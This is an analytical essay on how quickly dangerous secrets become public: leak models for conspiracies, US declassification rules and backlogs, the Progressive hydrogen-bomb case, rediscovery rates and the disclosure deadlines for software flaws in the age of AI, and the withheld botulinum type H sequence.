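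The model is much less useful for predicting how long a particular secret will last, because p is close to a guess. For PRISM, Grimes used the size of the whole NSA, although far fewer people would have known about the programme. He overcounted deliberately, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) thought the true number might be in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, p would be about a hundred times higher.

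Using only secrets that got out causes an error in the other direction, because it leaves out secrets that are still being kept. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can know how many conspiracies remain hidden. Grimes acknowledged the problem but expected the overcounting to outweigh it, which nobody can check.

Hagen also doubts that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 a technician named Mark Klein alleged that the telephone company AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and little came of it. Snowden, unlike Klein, had proof. This objection is weaker for hazardous information, since a foreign intelligence service may still learn where to look from a rumour that newspapers ignore. The model also leaves out theft, inference and independent discovery, so it understates the chance that a rival will learn a secret.

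The paper also contained a mathematical error, which readers raised within a week in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). When the number of people who know changes over time, the original formula multiplied the elapsed years by the current rate, as if the group had always been its present size. For a group of 5,000 that halves every ten years, with p at 5 in a million, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell. But a secret that is out cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product with a sum over the years:

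L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫ φ(s) ds), taken from 0 to t.

In the same example, the chance now climbs towards about 30% and levels off as the group dies out. The results for groups of constant size, including the table above, did not change. If Grimes is right that leaks come from living people and that p stays the same, an old secret that nobody new has to learn gets safer every year. Robbins doubts both assumptions, because people leave papers behind when they die and guard a secret less carefully once it matters less.

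### Swire's declining half-life

If a group of 1,000 people kept secrets with a half-life of 170 years, most of the secrets would outlast the usual schedules for releasing them. But Swire (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, argued that many intelligence secrets that would once have lasted 25 years or more now come out much sooner. Swire, a law professor, had served on the group that reviewed American surveillance for President Obama after Snowden's disclosures. The paper's main evidence is the breach at the Office of Personnel Management and a string of other large data thefts.

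The first of Swire's three causes is cheaper computing, which makes secrets easier to copy, publish and piece together. Daniel Ellsberg struggled to find a newspaper that would print the Pentagon Papers, and the *New York Times* held back its report on warrantless wiretapping from before the 2004 election until December 2005. WikiLeaks could publish secrets without a newspaper's permission. RAND's *Defining a New Paradigm for Government Secrecy* (2015) notes that in the typewriter era, officials numbered the copies of their most sensitive documents and locked them in safes, so they could keep track of who had seen each one.

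The second cause is a change in who keeps the secrets. Agencies used to employ staff for life but now rely on contractors and on technologists who often dislike secrecy. Nobody Swire spoke to in the intelligence agencies called Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company estimated that over 90% of the staff there would.

The third is a change in how agencies spy. During the Cold War they listened from outside the Soviet bloc to communications that few Westerners used. Now their targets carry the same phones as everybody else, so a programme to break into those phones affects ordinary citizens, and insiders have more reason to expose it. Unlike passive listening, breaking into a system can also leave traces that its owner may find. The data often belong to young companies with no history of keeping government secrets, such as Instagram, which had 30 million users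 and 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012.

Swire advises officials to plan for disclosure. Before approving a secret operation, they should ask how it would look on the front page of a newspaper and consult people outside the agencies, because insiders are bad at predicting how outsiders will react. A falling half-life would support this advice. At a constant expiry rate, an operation has a 24% chance of becoming public within ten years if the half-life is 25 years, and a 75% chance if it is five.

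But Swire did not measure a half-life, for 2015 or any earlier date. To show a decline, someone would have to compare similar sets of secrets from two periods and see how many of each had come out by the same age. A list of breaches can't show this, because it leaves out the secrets that held and may grow simply as the number of secrets to steal grows. US agencies made over 55 million decisions in fiscal 2016 to classify material that drew on existing secrets, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). The three causes are plausible, and they make it risky to assume that a secret will last 25 years, but officials can't work out a replacement number from them.

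### The American timetable

The United States sets its dates by rule. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, is still the basis of the system, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) treated it as the governing order in December 2025. Staff of the National Security Council set out to overhaul the rules in 2022. That effort found some improvements but produced no new policy, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). (The office, part of the National Archives, supervises classification across the government.)

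The order works in stages. It applies the automatic deadlines only to records of permanent historical value, since agencies may eventually destroy the rest.

| Age of the record | What happens | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| When created | An official names an end date or event; the default is 10 years, or up to 25 for sensitive material | Everything, until that date or event |
| 25 years | Classification ends on 31 December, whether or not anyone has reviewed the record | Information in nine exempt categories, such as codes, war plans still in effect and intelligence methods still in use |
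| 50 years | Most exemptions end | Identities of human sources, key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction and, in extraordinary cases, other specific information |
| 75 years | The remaining exemptions end | Only specific information that an agency asks to keep and an interagency panel agrees to |

The stages roughly follow the reasons for secrecy. Someone who became an informant at 25 may well be alive 50 years later but probably not 75 years later, although their children may be. Weapon designs are on the list because they can stay useful however old they are. The order prohibits indefinite classification, but the last row of the table has no upper limit, so an agency could keep a secret for a century if it kept persuading the panel.

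Officials don't always do the first step properly. The oversight office examined nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify and for how long, and found problems in eight. One did not properly specify when secrecy should end.

The 25-year deadline also does less than its name suggests. Before the deadline, reviewers look for exempt information, and a record often contains information from several agencies, each of which wants to check its own part. The National Archives cannot declassify another agency's secrets, so it sends the record back to the agency that wrote it, which may refer parts of it to other agencies. Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) attributes delays of decades to these referrals. Anyone can request a review and appeal a refusal, but most appeals take many years, according to LLRX's *Unlocking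 History* (2024).

The records of the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 2001, show how slow declassification can be even when influential people want it. The commission wanted its records made public as fully as possible. The Public Interest Declassification Board advises the president but cannot declassify anything. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) asks for the release of 17 interview records and a 7,000-word summary of what the president's daily intelligence briefings had reported about al-Qaeda and Afghanistan in the three years before the attacks.

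Officials released the interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney in November 2022. The interviews with Condoleezza Rice, the CIA director George Tenet and several others were still unreleased in September 2026, when the board's blog post *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026) reported that the appeals panel was reviewing them. Intelligence reports from 2001 reach the 25-year deadline at the end of 2026. The commission did most of its interviews in 2003 and 2004, so those records would not reach it until the end of 2028 or 2029.

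### Backlogs and overclassification

Nobody knows how many secrets the US government has. The oversight office's last counts are for fiscal 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 decisions to make something secret for the first time and 49 million decisions to classify material derived from existing secrets. The number of first-time decisions fell by 27% in fiscal 2016 and rose by 49% in fiscal 2017. The office stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data were too poor to use.

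Figures on declassification are also patchy. In fiscal 2016 agencies reviewed 102 million pages and declassified 44 million. In August 2026 the Air Force said its department had a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper alone, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. That is more than the whole government reviewed in fiscal 2016. In fiscal 2024 the government had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working on declassification, of whom only 390 handled automatic declassification and 539 handled freedom of information requests.

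Historians and transparency advocates see the backlog as a symptom of overclassification, the classifying of information that doesn't need it. Lauren Harper argues in the Knight Institute's article that officials classify by habit because nobody has defined "damage to the national security", the standard for every classification decision. The State Department may agree to release a document that the CIA then insists on keeping secret. Harper wants Congress to define the standard, penalize agencies that habitually overclassify, and make every agency spend 10% of its secrecy costs on declassification.

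Many officials now agree with at least part of this. The oversight office told the president in 2025 that overclassification erodes public trust and puts national security at risk. In October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the Pentagon's deputy head, complained that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and keep the military from getting data it needs, and he ordered a trial of AI tools to help with the work. These tools might help people get through old pages faster, but somebody still has to decide whether a 40-year-old method would help an enemy.

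That decision can be hard, and it is the main reason officials give for caution. The CIA kept six documents about invisible ink, written in 1917 and 1918, secret until 2011. Critics found this absurd, but the agency said the old recipes still had some relevance to later methods and that only recent advances in technology had made them safe to release. Human sources raise a more serious worry, because an old file may identify an informant whose family still lives under the same government. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, reported that after President Trump said in 2026 that one of his officials could declassify "whatever" he wanted, a former official warned that a broad release could expose hacking methods, damage relations with other countries and get people killed. The warning was not specifically about old records, but age removes these dangers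 only if the hacking method is no longer used or the people concerned have died.

### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

The 25-, 50- and 75-year deadlines do not apply to information about nuclear weapons, which is covered by a separate law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines *Restricted Data* as information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of their explosive material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is automatically secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government, and it stays secret until the Department of Energy decides that publishing it would pose no undue risk.

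*The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, tested this rule in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for it about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents and pieced the account together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. When the magazine's editors sent the Department of Energy part of the draft to check, the government asked a federal court to block publication. It argued that the article contained Restricted Data even if every fact in it came from a public source.

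Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner, and he considered that possible harm grave enough to outweigh the magazine's right to publish. While the magazine appealed, a researcher found a government report with sensitive details of bomb design on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials said that somebody had declassified it by mistake. On 16 September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

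The injunction had lasted less than six months. No higher court decided whether the government may ban such an article, so the rule that nuclear secrets are secret from birth is still law. The case shows that a legal ban without an end date could not keep the general principle of the hydrogen bomb secret once several people outside the government could work it out. The lawsuit probably made matters worse, since readers could infer from it that Morland's account was close enough to the truth to worry the government. The case is weaker evidence about the details, because the Department of Energy later declassified a one-sentence description of the principle but kept any elaboration secret, and the article did not supply the measurements and engineering experience needed to build a working bomb.

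Peacetime secrecy orders on patents must be renewed every year, but they seldom lapse. The Federation of American Scientists, which collects the patent office's figures, counted about 6,000 in force in 2022, and officials usually lift only a few dozen a year. If that rate of less than 1% a year stayed constant, the orders would have a half-life of more than 69 years. A yearly review ends few restrictions if the agency that asked for secrecy also decides whether to keep it and loses nothing by renewing it.

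### Taking records back

Between 1999 and 2006 the CIA, the Air Force and other agencies tried to undo the release of thousands of records by removing them from the open shelves of the National Archives. They thought a large declassification effort in the late 1990s had let through documents they should have been able to check first. They worked under agreements that kept the programme secret, but in 2005 Matthew Aid, a historian of intelligence, noticed that documents he had copied years earlier were no longer there.

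Some of the withdrawals made no sense as a way to protect secrets. In 2001, reviewers withdrew a 1948 memorandum about a plan to drop propaganda leaflets from balloons over communist countries, even though the State Department had published it five years earlier in its history of American foreign policy. Another withdrawn document was an intelligence estimate from October 1950 that China would probably not enter the Korean War. China entered within weeks. Historians, who still had their own copies, suspected that the agencies were hiding embarrassments. When the story broke in February 2006, the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, put some of the withdrawn documents online.

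The oversight office audited the programme that spring and found that agencies had withdrawn more than 25,000 records since 1995. In a sample of 1,353, 64% met the standard for classification, about 24% clearly did not, and another 12% were doubtful. Both sides could cite these results, because reviewers had been wrong or possibly wrong to withdraw more than a third of the sampled records, but the original release had included many that the rules would have protected. The Department of Energy separately searched many millions of pages of old files and found several thousand pages of nuclear weapons information that other agencies had released by mistake.

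Even if a record met the standard, withdrawing it did not necessarily do any good. Removing a document that nobody had read could make it secret again. If even one person had copied it, removal kept it from other historians but not from that person, and a foreign intelligence service that had searched the same shelves would still have its own copies. Publicity about the removals then made the documents more interesting than they had been for fifty years. The 2009 order lets agencies reclassify a released record only if they can recover it quietly, which becomes harder as more copies are made.

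## Disclosure deadlines for software flaws

Software flaws are the best-measured case of dangerous information becoming less dangerous over time, because thousands of people look for them and record when they find, report and repair them. A flaw here is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended, such as read private files or take control of the computer. A description of the flaw is hazardous as long as people run the faulty version.

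Finders usually report a flaw privately to the program's developers and promise to keep the details secret for a set period, often 90 days. In November 2026 two prominent finders, Google's Project Zero team and the AI company Anthropic, announced three days apart that they would shorten this embargo, eventually to 30 days for serious flaws. Both said they were doing so because AI tools have made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw before the embargo ends.

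### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser on 1 March and reports it to the developers the same day, with a 90-day disclosure deadline. The flaw may have been in the code for years, leaving users at risk from anyone who had found it and kept quiet. The report lets the developers start work on a repair, called a patch, but does not protect users yet.

Until the patch is ready, users' safety depends on nobody else finding the flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives an example from Google's Chrome browser. One person reported a flaw on 21 March 2012, a second party reported it on 28 March, and on 4 April a member of Chrome's security team noted that Google had found it too. All three wanted the flaw fixed, but a fourth finder who wanted to exploit it would probably have left no record.

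Suppose the browser's developers release their patch on 20 May. Users who install it immediately are protected from the flaw. The risk rises for everyone else, because an attacker can study the patch to find the flaw. Silvanovich (2026) calls the time between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap" in *Policy and Disclosure*, the post that sets out Project Zero's new rules.

The deadline arrives on 30 May, and the researcher publishes the details. Defenders can use them to check their own systems, but the details also help attackers who lacked the skill to find the flaw or understand the patch. If the developers had missed the deadline, publication would have put every user at risk with no patch to install.

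### How long undisclosed flaws last

An embargo is worth keeping only if other people are slow to find the flaw. The best evidence from before the present AI tools is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation. It uses the records of a private group that looked for unknown flaws and wrote exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The group kept most of its flaws secret, so the records show how long a flaw stays unknown when its finder says nothing. Ablon and Bogart thought the collection resembled what a sophisticated government might hold.

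For 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart knew when the group had found the flaw and whether it was still secret. Outsiders had found and published 63 of these flaws by the end of the study. The other 64 were still secret, so their full lifetimes were unknown (censored), and Ablon and Bogart used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate the survival curve. To get a mean, they extended the curve beyond their data by assuming a constant expiry rate, which came to 0.145 a year. This gives a mean life of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8).

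| Share of flaws that have become public | Time estimated from the records | Time at a constant rate with the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| Half | 5.1 years | 4.8 years |
| Three quarters | 9.5 years | 9.6 years |

The constant rate fits well except at the start. It implies that 13.5% of flaws become public in their first year, but about 21% did. Over the next four years, an average of about 11% of the remaining flaws became public each year. A mixture of easy and hard flaws would explain this, as a similar mixture might for leaked credentials, because other people soon find the easy ones and the harder ones remain. Ablon and Bogart could not tell in advance which flaws would be found quickly. The type of flaw, the operating system and whether the source code was public made no statistically significant difference, although with so few flaws they could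 have missed a real effect. The close match in the last row is partly luck, because only three exploits remained under observation after nine years and just one of them determined the figure.

Ablon and Bogart left some flaws out of the survival curve. Thirteen of these were in software that nobody maintained any longer, so the flaws would never be patched, and the report calls them immortal. Another 21 disappeared from current versions when developers rewrote the code, apparently without noticing the flaws, but still worked against anyone running an old version.

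### Two estimates of rediscovery

Ablon and Bogart also report that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws each year. This figure is lower than the 13.5% annual expiry rate, although both count the same event, because they calculated the two differently. For the lower figure, they imagined a holder who checks the stock once a year, removes the flaws that have become public, and records what share of the stock those were. This stock included flaws in unmaintained software, flaws no longer present in current versions, and flaws of uncertain status. These made up roughly 45% of the stock in a typical year, and none of them counted as rediscovered, so a 13.5% loss among the rest would be only about 7.4% of the whole.

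They then took the median of the yearly figures, which gives no extra weight to the worst years. The median is even more misleading over short periods. The median loss over 90 days was 0.87%, and over 30 days it was zero, because in most months nobody published any of the group's flaws.

Both rates also exclude rediscoveries that the second finder keeps secret. Ablon points out in conference slides with the same title as the study that comparing several private collections with one another would be ideal, whereas the study compared one private collection with the public record.

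Herr and colleagues examined the records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that two separate parties had reported the same flaw to its developers in 12.7% of cases.

| Software | Flaws examined | Reported by a second party | Reported by a second party within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 14.0% | not given |
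| Android (phone system) | 352 | 21.9% | 20.2% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 3.5% | not given |

The three-month figures are 11 and 23 times RAND's 0.87%. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kinds of flaws counted. The professionals in RAND's group kept flaws that could be turned into working exploits, whereas the flaws people report to developers include many that are easy to find. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes for people who find flaws, fit this explanation. Duplicate reports were filed for 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity grades.

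The two studies also defined a second finder differently. RAND counted only people who made the flaw public, while Herr and colleagues counted anyone who reported it, including the developers' own testers. In an earlier version of their paper, they also counted some flaws that Google's automatic testing system had reported twice. Removing these and other false duplicates lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

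Even the corrected rates may be too low. People have little reason to report a flaw after the patch comes out, so Herr and colleagues could count a second finder only if that person reported it before then. Developers also fail to record some duplicates. OpenSSL's own list credits only one finder for Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in its code for years before two teams found it within days of each other in 2014.

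US agencies keep some flaws secret for spying and use a formal process to decide which ones to report to developers instead. Keeping a flaw does less harm if rivals seldom find the same one, so governments have an interest in the lower estimate of how often flaws are rediscovered. Herr and colleagues' only direct evidence was a leak of National Security Agency hacking tools by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Somebody else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak, but nobody outside the agency knows how typical those five were.

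### What 90 days of secrecy costs

At RAND's 5.7% a year, the chance that someone finds and publishes a flaw during a 90-day embargo is

1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365) ≈ 1.4%.

At that rate of rediscovery, a 90-day embargo adds little risk. Developers get three months to write and test a patch, and more than 98 in 100 flaws stay secret during that time. The case for an embargo is much weaker if rediscovery is many times faster.

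| Rediscovery rate | Found within 30 days | Found within 60 days | Found within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 10 times RAND's | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 30 times RAND's | 13% | 25% | 35% |

In the bottom row, somebody else knows about more than a third of the flaws by the time a 90-day embargo ends. The embargo also hides the flaws from users, who could have switched off the faulty features if they had known.

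The top row was probably never right for the newly reported flaws that embargoes cover, because RAND's 5.7% describes a stock that includes many old flaws. If we instead spread the first-year loss of 21% evenly over the year, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is already between 5% and 6%.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that some projects are now near the bottom row. Linux developer Willy Tarreau wrote in *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026) that the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Duplicate reports were arriving daily, which had never happened before. Clemens Lang (2026) of the software company Red Hat saw independent groups with AI tools report the same flaw within the embargo period. Douglas Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws in the file-sharing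 software Samba were reported more than once.

If all of Samba's duplicates arrived within 90 days, which Bagnall does not say, the rate would be about 28 times RAND's. But RAND's collection is the wrong comparison for flaws that people report. A rate of one third is only about two and a half times the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found in 2017, and about one and a half times their figure for Android. Reports like Samba's are also developers' impressions of their own projects, and people who report flaws openly may behave differently from people who attack. Rediscovery has very likely become more common, but ten years ago people were already rediscovering a substantial share of flaws in some software within 90 days.

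There is little sign so far that attackers favour the flaws AI tools find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that, in data for the first half of 2026, attackers were known to have used 14 of 1,061 such flaws. That is 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. But the same percentage means more attacks if AI tools multiply the number of known flaws.

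### The deadlines of November 2026

From 2021, Project Zero gave developers up to 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days of "soak time" for users to install the patch, before publishing the details. Silvanovich's post of 13 November ended the soak time immediately. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after it reports a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. This deadline drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

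Because the disclosure period now continues after a patch is released, it has to cover both the repair and the installation. Developers who release a patch on day 10 of a 60-day period give users 50 days to update, while those who release it on day 59 give them one. Silvanovich presents this as an incentive to fix flaws and get patches to users faster.

The change also saves Project Zero work. The team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year, and it often had to write to developers several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. A disclosure date that doesn't depend on whether the flaw is fixed needs no negotiation, and a machine can apply it.

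Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed on 16 November. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company will replace its 90-day deadline with deadlines of 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for the rest. If the developers don't answer, it will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch exists, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. A separate seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using is unchanged.

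Neither organisation published figures showing how much more common rediscovery has become. Anthropic must have some of the data, since it reports thousands of flaws and hears back from developers. VulnCheck, a security company that analysed Anthropic's public list, found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, a rival AI team, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL first.

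A shorter disclosure deadline does not reduce the delay before a flaw is reported, because the deadline starts only when the finder sends the report. Anthropic (2026) says on its public dashboard that it has confirmed many flaws that it does not yet have the capacity to report. Someone else could find these flaws before Anthropic reports them.

### Whether severity should set the date

Anthropic gives developers less time to fix a serious flaw, while Project Zero gives them the same time for every flaw. Silvanovich argues that severity affects only how much harm an attacker could do, not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. On this view, developers may choose to leave a minor flaw unfixed for longer, but attackers are no less likely to find it in the meantime.

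In the Bugcrowd figures, finders ran into the less severe flaws more often, which suggests that severity affects the chance of discovery in the opposite direction to Anthropic's schedule. But the case for Anthropic's order also depends on the damage a flaw can do. Expected harm is the chance of discovery multiplied by the damage, and taking over a computer can easily be more than twice as bad as crashing a program. Developers who cannot fix everything in a month also need to know what to fix first.

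The two policies differ less in practice than the argument suggests. Project Zero says it reports only serious flaws, so from 2028 both organisations will give developers 30 days for most of the serious flaws they report.

### Objections to shorter deadlines

Many of the people who must meet these deadlines are overworked. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complaining that the project's security list had become almost unmanageable because so many people were finding the same things with the same tools. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), the company had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software by 22 May 2026 and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, those totals had risen to 5,087 and 629. Between those dates, the projects received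 about 150 reports a week from Anthropic alone and released about 23 patches a week in response.

Comparing reports with repairs is a little unfair. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic had sent more than half of them without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. The company replies that AI also speeds up repairs. It promises to send a suggested patch where it can and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports at once. The new deadlines will not apply to AI-found flaws that no human has reviewed. These measures should help, but so far there have been more than six reports for every repair.

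A more basic objection is that a deadline developers cannot meet makes an unfixed flaw public. Suppose rediscovery runs at 30 times RAND's rate and all developers take the full 90 days they now have. Other people then find 35% of the flaws before the patch. If a 30-day deadline makes a share *s* of developers finish in 30 days, while the rest still take 90, the share of flaws that somebody else learns about before the patch is

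13% × *s* + 100% × (1 − *s*).

This falls below 35% only if *s* is more than about 75%. At RAND's original rate, 99% of developers would have to speed up. So faster rediscovery makes a short deadline much easier to justify, but only if most developers can keep to it. The comparison favours the short deadline by treating rediscovery by one other person as being as bad as publication to the whole world, but it also leaves out a benefit of publishing, which is that some users could protect themselves once they know about the flaw.

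The developers Project Zero consulted raised this danger, and Silvanovich gives it as the reason for cutting the period in steps. They also worried that some developers might fix flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones from finders who set no deadline, and that others might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. The gradual schedule gives the second group time to improve. It does not remove the incentive to fix less serious flaws first, and a deadline that ignores severity probably strengthens that incentive.

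Some developers would go further and drop embargoes. In the mailing-list discussion that Lang joined, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, because anyone who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Bagnall answered that the same tools make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, which is a reason to coordinate fixes even if disclosure is hard to control. When several companies distribute the same program, the first to patch it gives attackers a clue they can use against the other companies' customers.

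Other systems are hard to patch. Fixing a hospital device or a power station may take months of testing, and fixing a flaw in a shared technical standard may require many companies to agree on a change. Anthropic says it will negotiate disclosure dates for critical infrastructure and for flaws in standards. Project Zero will still make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. But Silvanovich advises every developer to plan for sudden disclosure, such as by preparing to switch off part of a program, because an attacker may find the flaw first and will not agree to wait for a patch.

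A disclosure deadline does not help if nobody is left to fix the flaw. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who warns of a growing danger from old systems that their makers no longer support. The flaws RAND called immortal were in systems like these.

### After the patch

A patch makes a flaw stale only on the computers that have installed it. A tool leaked by the Shadow Brokers made possible WannaCry, a program that spread from computer to computer around the world in May 2017. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Ablon and Bogart describe a slower case, in which the security company Rapid7 examined networking code in 2012 that developers had rewritten two years before. Many home routers were still running the old version, which had serious flaws.

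How well soak time, the delay between releasing a patch and publishing the flaw's details, protects people depends on whether attackers need those details. Suppose half of the users who haven't yet installed a patch do so every 30 days. If the finder publishes the details on the day of the patch, every user is exposed to attackers who rely on them. Waiting 30 days halves the number of exposed users, and waiting 90 days cuts it to an eighth. Waiting doesn't protect anyone from attackers who can work out the flaw from the patch itself, because they can start on the first day.

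In RAND's records, the group took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw it had found into a working exploit. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time once they have the patch, and thinks soak time gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's 30-day wait makes sense only if a fair number of attackers still depend on the published details. Neither post gives figures on how many do or how quickly users install patches. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the developers release the fix, and carries a warning that this does not mean many people have installed it.

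Herr and colleagues note that users and organisations often put off installing patches for months or longer. Under the assumption above, about one computer in 5,000 would still be unpatched after a year, or 2,000 out of ten million. The true number is probably higher, because the remaining users are the careless ones and some devices cannot be patched. As with a list of stolen passwords, a small number of vulnerable computers is enough for an attacker who does not need a particular target.

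## Withholding biological findings until defences exist

Biologists have occasionally tried keeping a finding secret until a defence exists, however long that takes. A software company with 90 days to fix a flaw, by contrast, knows when the secrecy will end, whether or not its patch is ready. Under an event-triggered restriction like the biologists', secrecy can make it harder to develop the defence and to notice that it works.

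### The botulinum "type H" case

Botulinum toxin, a nerve poison made by bacteria, is the most poisonous substance known. By 1970 scientists had identified seven types, and antitoxins exist for all of them. In October 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health announced an eighth, which they called type H. They found it in a sample from a baby with botulism, and the antitoxins they tried did not stop it. They described the discovery in two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but left out the toxin's genetic sequence, which the journal normally requires authors to put in a public database.

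CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* explains why the scientists withheld the toxin's genetic sequence. They thought the sequence posed "an immediate and unusually serious risk to society", because someone could use it to make the toxin before doctors had a treatment. But they thought doctors needed to know that the new type existed. A California health official told Scientific American that even partial publication would speed up work on an antitoxin. The journal planned to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed, though its deputy editor could not say when that would be.

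Opinions differed on publishing the paper without the sequence. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) quotes one of the journal's reviewers, who agreed that the sequence was too risky to release at once but thought the paper had little value without it. The reviewer advised the researchers to wait a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publish everything. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, called the compromise responsible and expected an antitoxin fairly soon. They also listed questions the journal had left open, including which scientists could see the sequence and whether the withholding had any sunset provision.

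The US government's role in the decision was soon disputed. The journal's editors had written that the researchers consulted numerous federal agencies and "received approval" to publish without the sequence. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) replied for the Department of Health and Human Services that officials had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them, and had not recommended withholding anything. The California department had told journalists that it acted at the request of federal agencies, but now admitted that this was wrong.

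Federal officials wanted the bacterial strain that produced the toxin so that they could test their stockpiled antitoxins against it. According to NPR, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. In September 2012 an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote to Stephen Arnon, who led the California team, saying that he had run out of ways to pursue the request. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, asked for the sequence and was advised to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. He wanted at least part of the sequence so that laboratories elsewhere could recognise the toxin in a patient.

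Some specialists doubted that the toxin was new. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, argued that the published results pointed to a hybrid of known types, and questioned whether anyone had checked that the antitoxins used in the tests were effective. But Johnson had asked for the strain or the sequence without success, and could not determine from the papers alone whether the toxin was new.

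The CDC had an answer less than a year after it received the strain. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* reported in December 2014 that the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked. By then California had handed decisions about the strain and the sequence to the federal government. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence that month. The CDC's full study, Maslanka and colleagues' *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H*, appeared in June 2015 and found that existing antitoxins completely eliminated the toxin's effects. Susan Maslanka, its first author, told CIDRAP News that the California team might have used an older and weaker product, though she called this a guess.

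### When secrecy delays its own end

The restriction was supposed to last until an effective antitoxin existed. One had existed all along, so the condition for release had been met before the papers came out, but hardly anyone could find this out. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the secrecy reduced the number of groups who could work on countermeasures and made the threat harder to assess.

Leaving the sequence out of the papers was probably not the main obstacle to testing the CDC's antitoxins, because the CDC needed the bacteria for the tests and could have run them in 2012 with the sequence still unpublished. Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, praised the journal for publishing a warning without the dangerous part, in a commentary that CIDRAP News summarised. But he thought other laboratories should have had the strain sooner, perhaps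 even before publication. He also thought the team could have shared the sequence under a confidentiality agreement. Because it did not, other scientists had to work out the sequence themselves.

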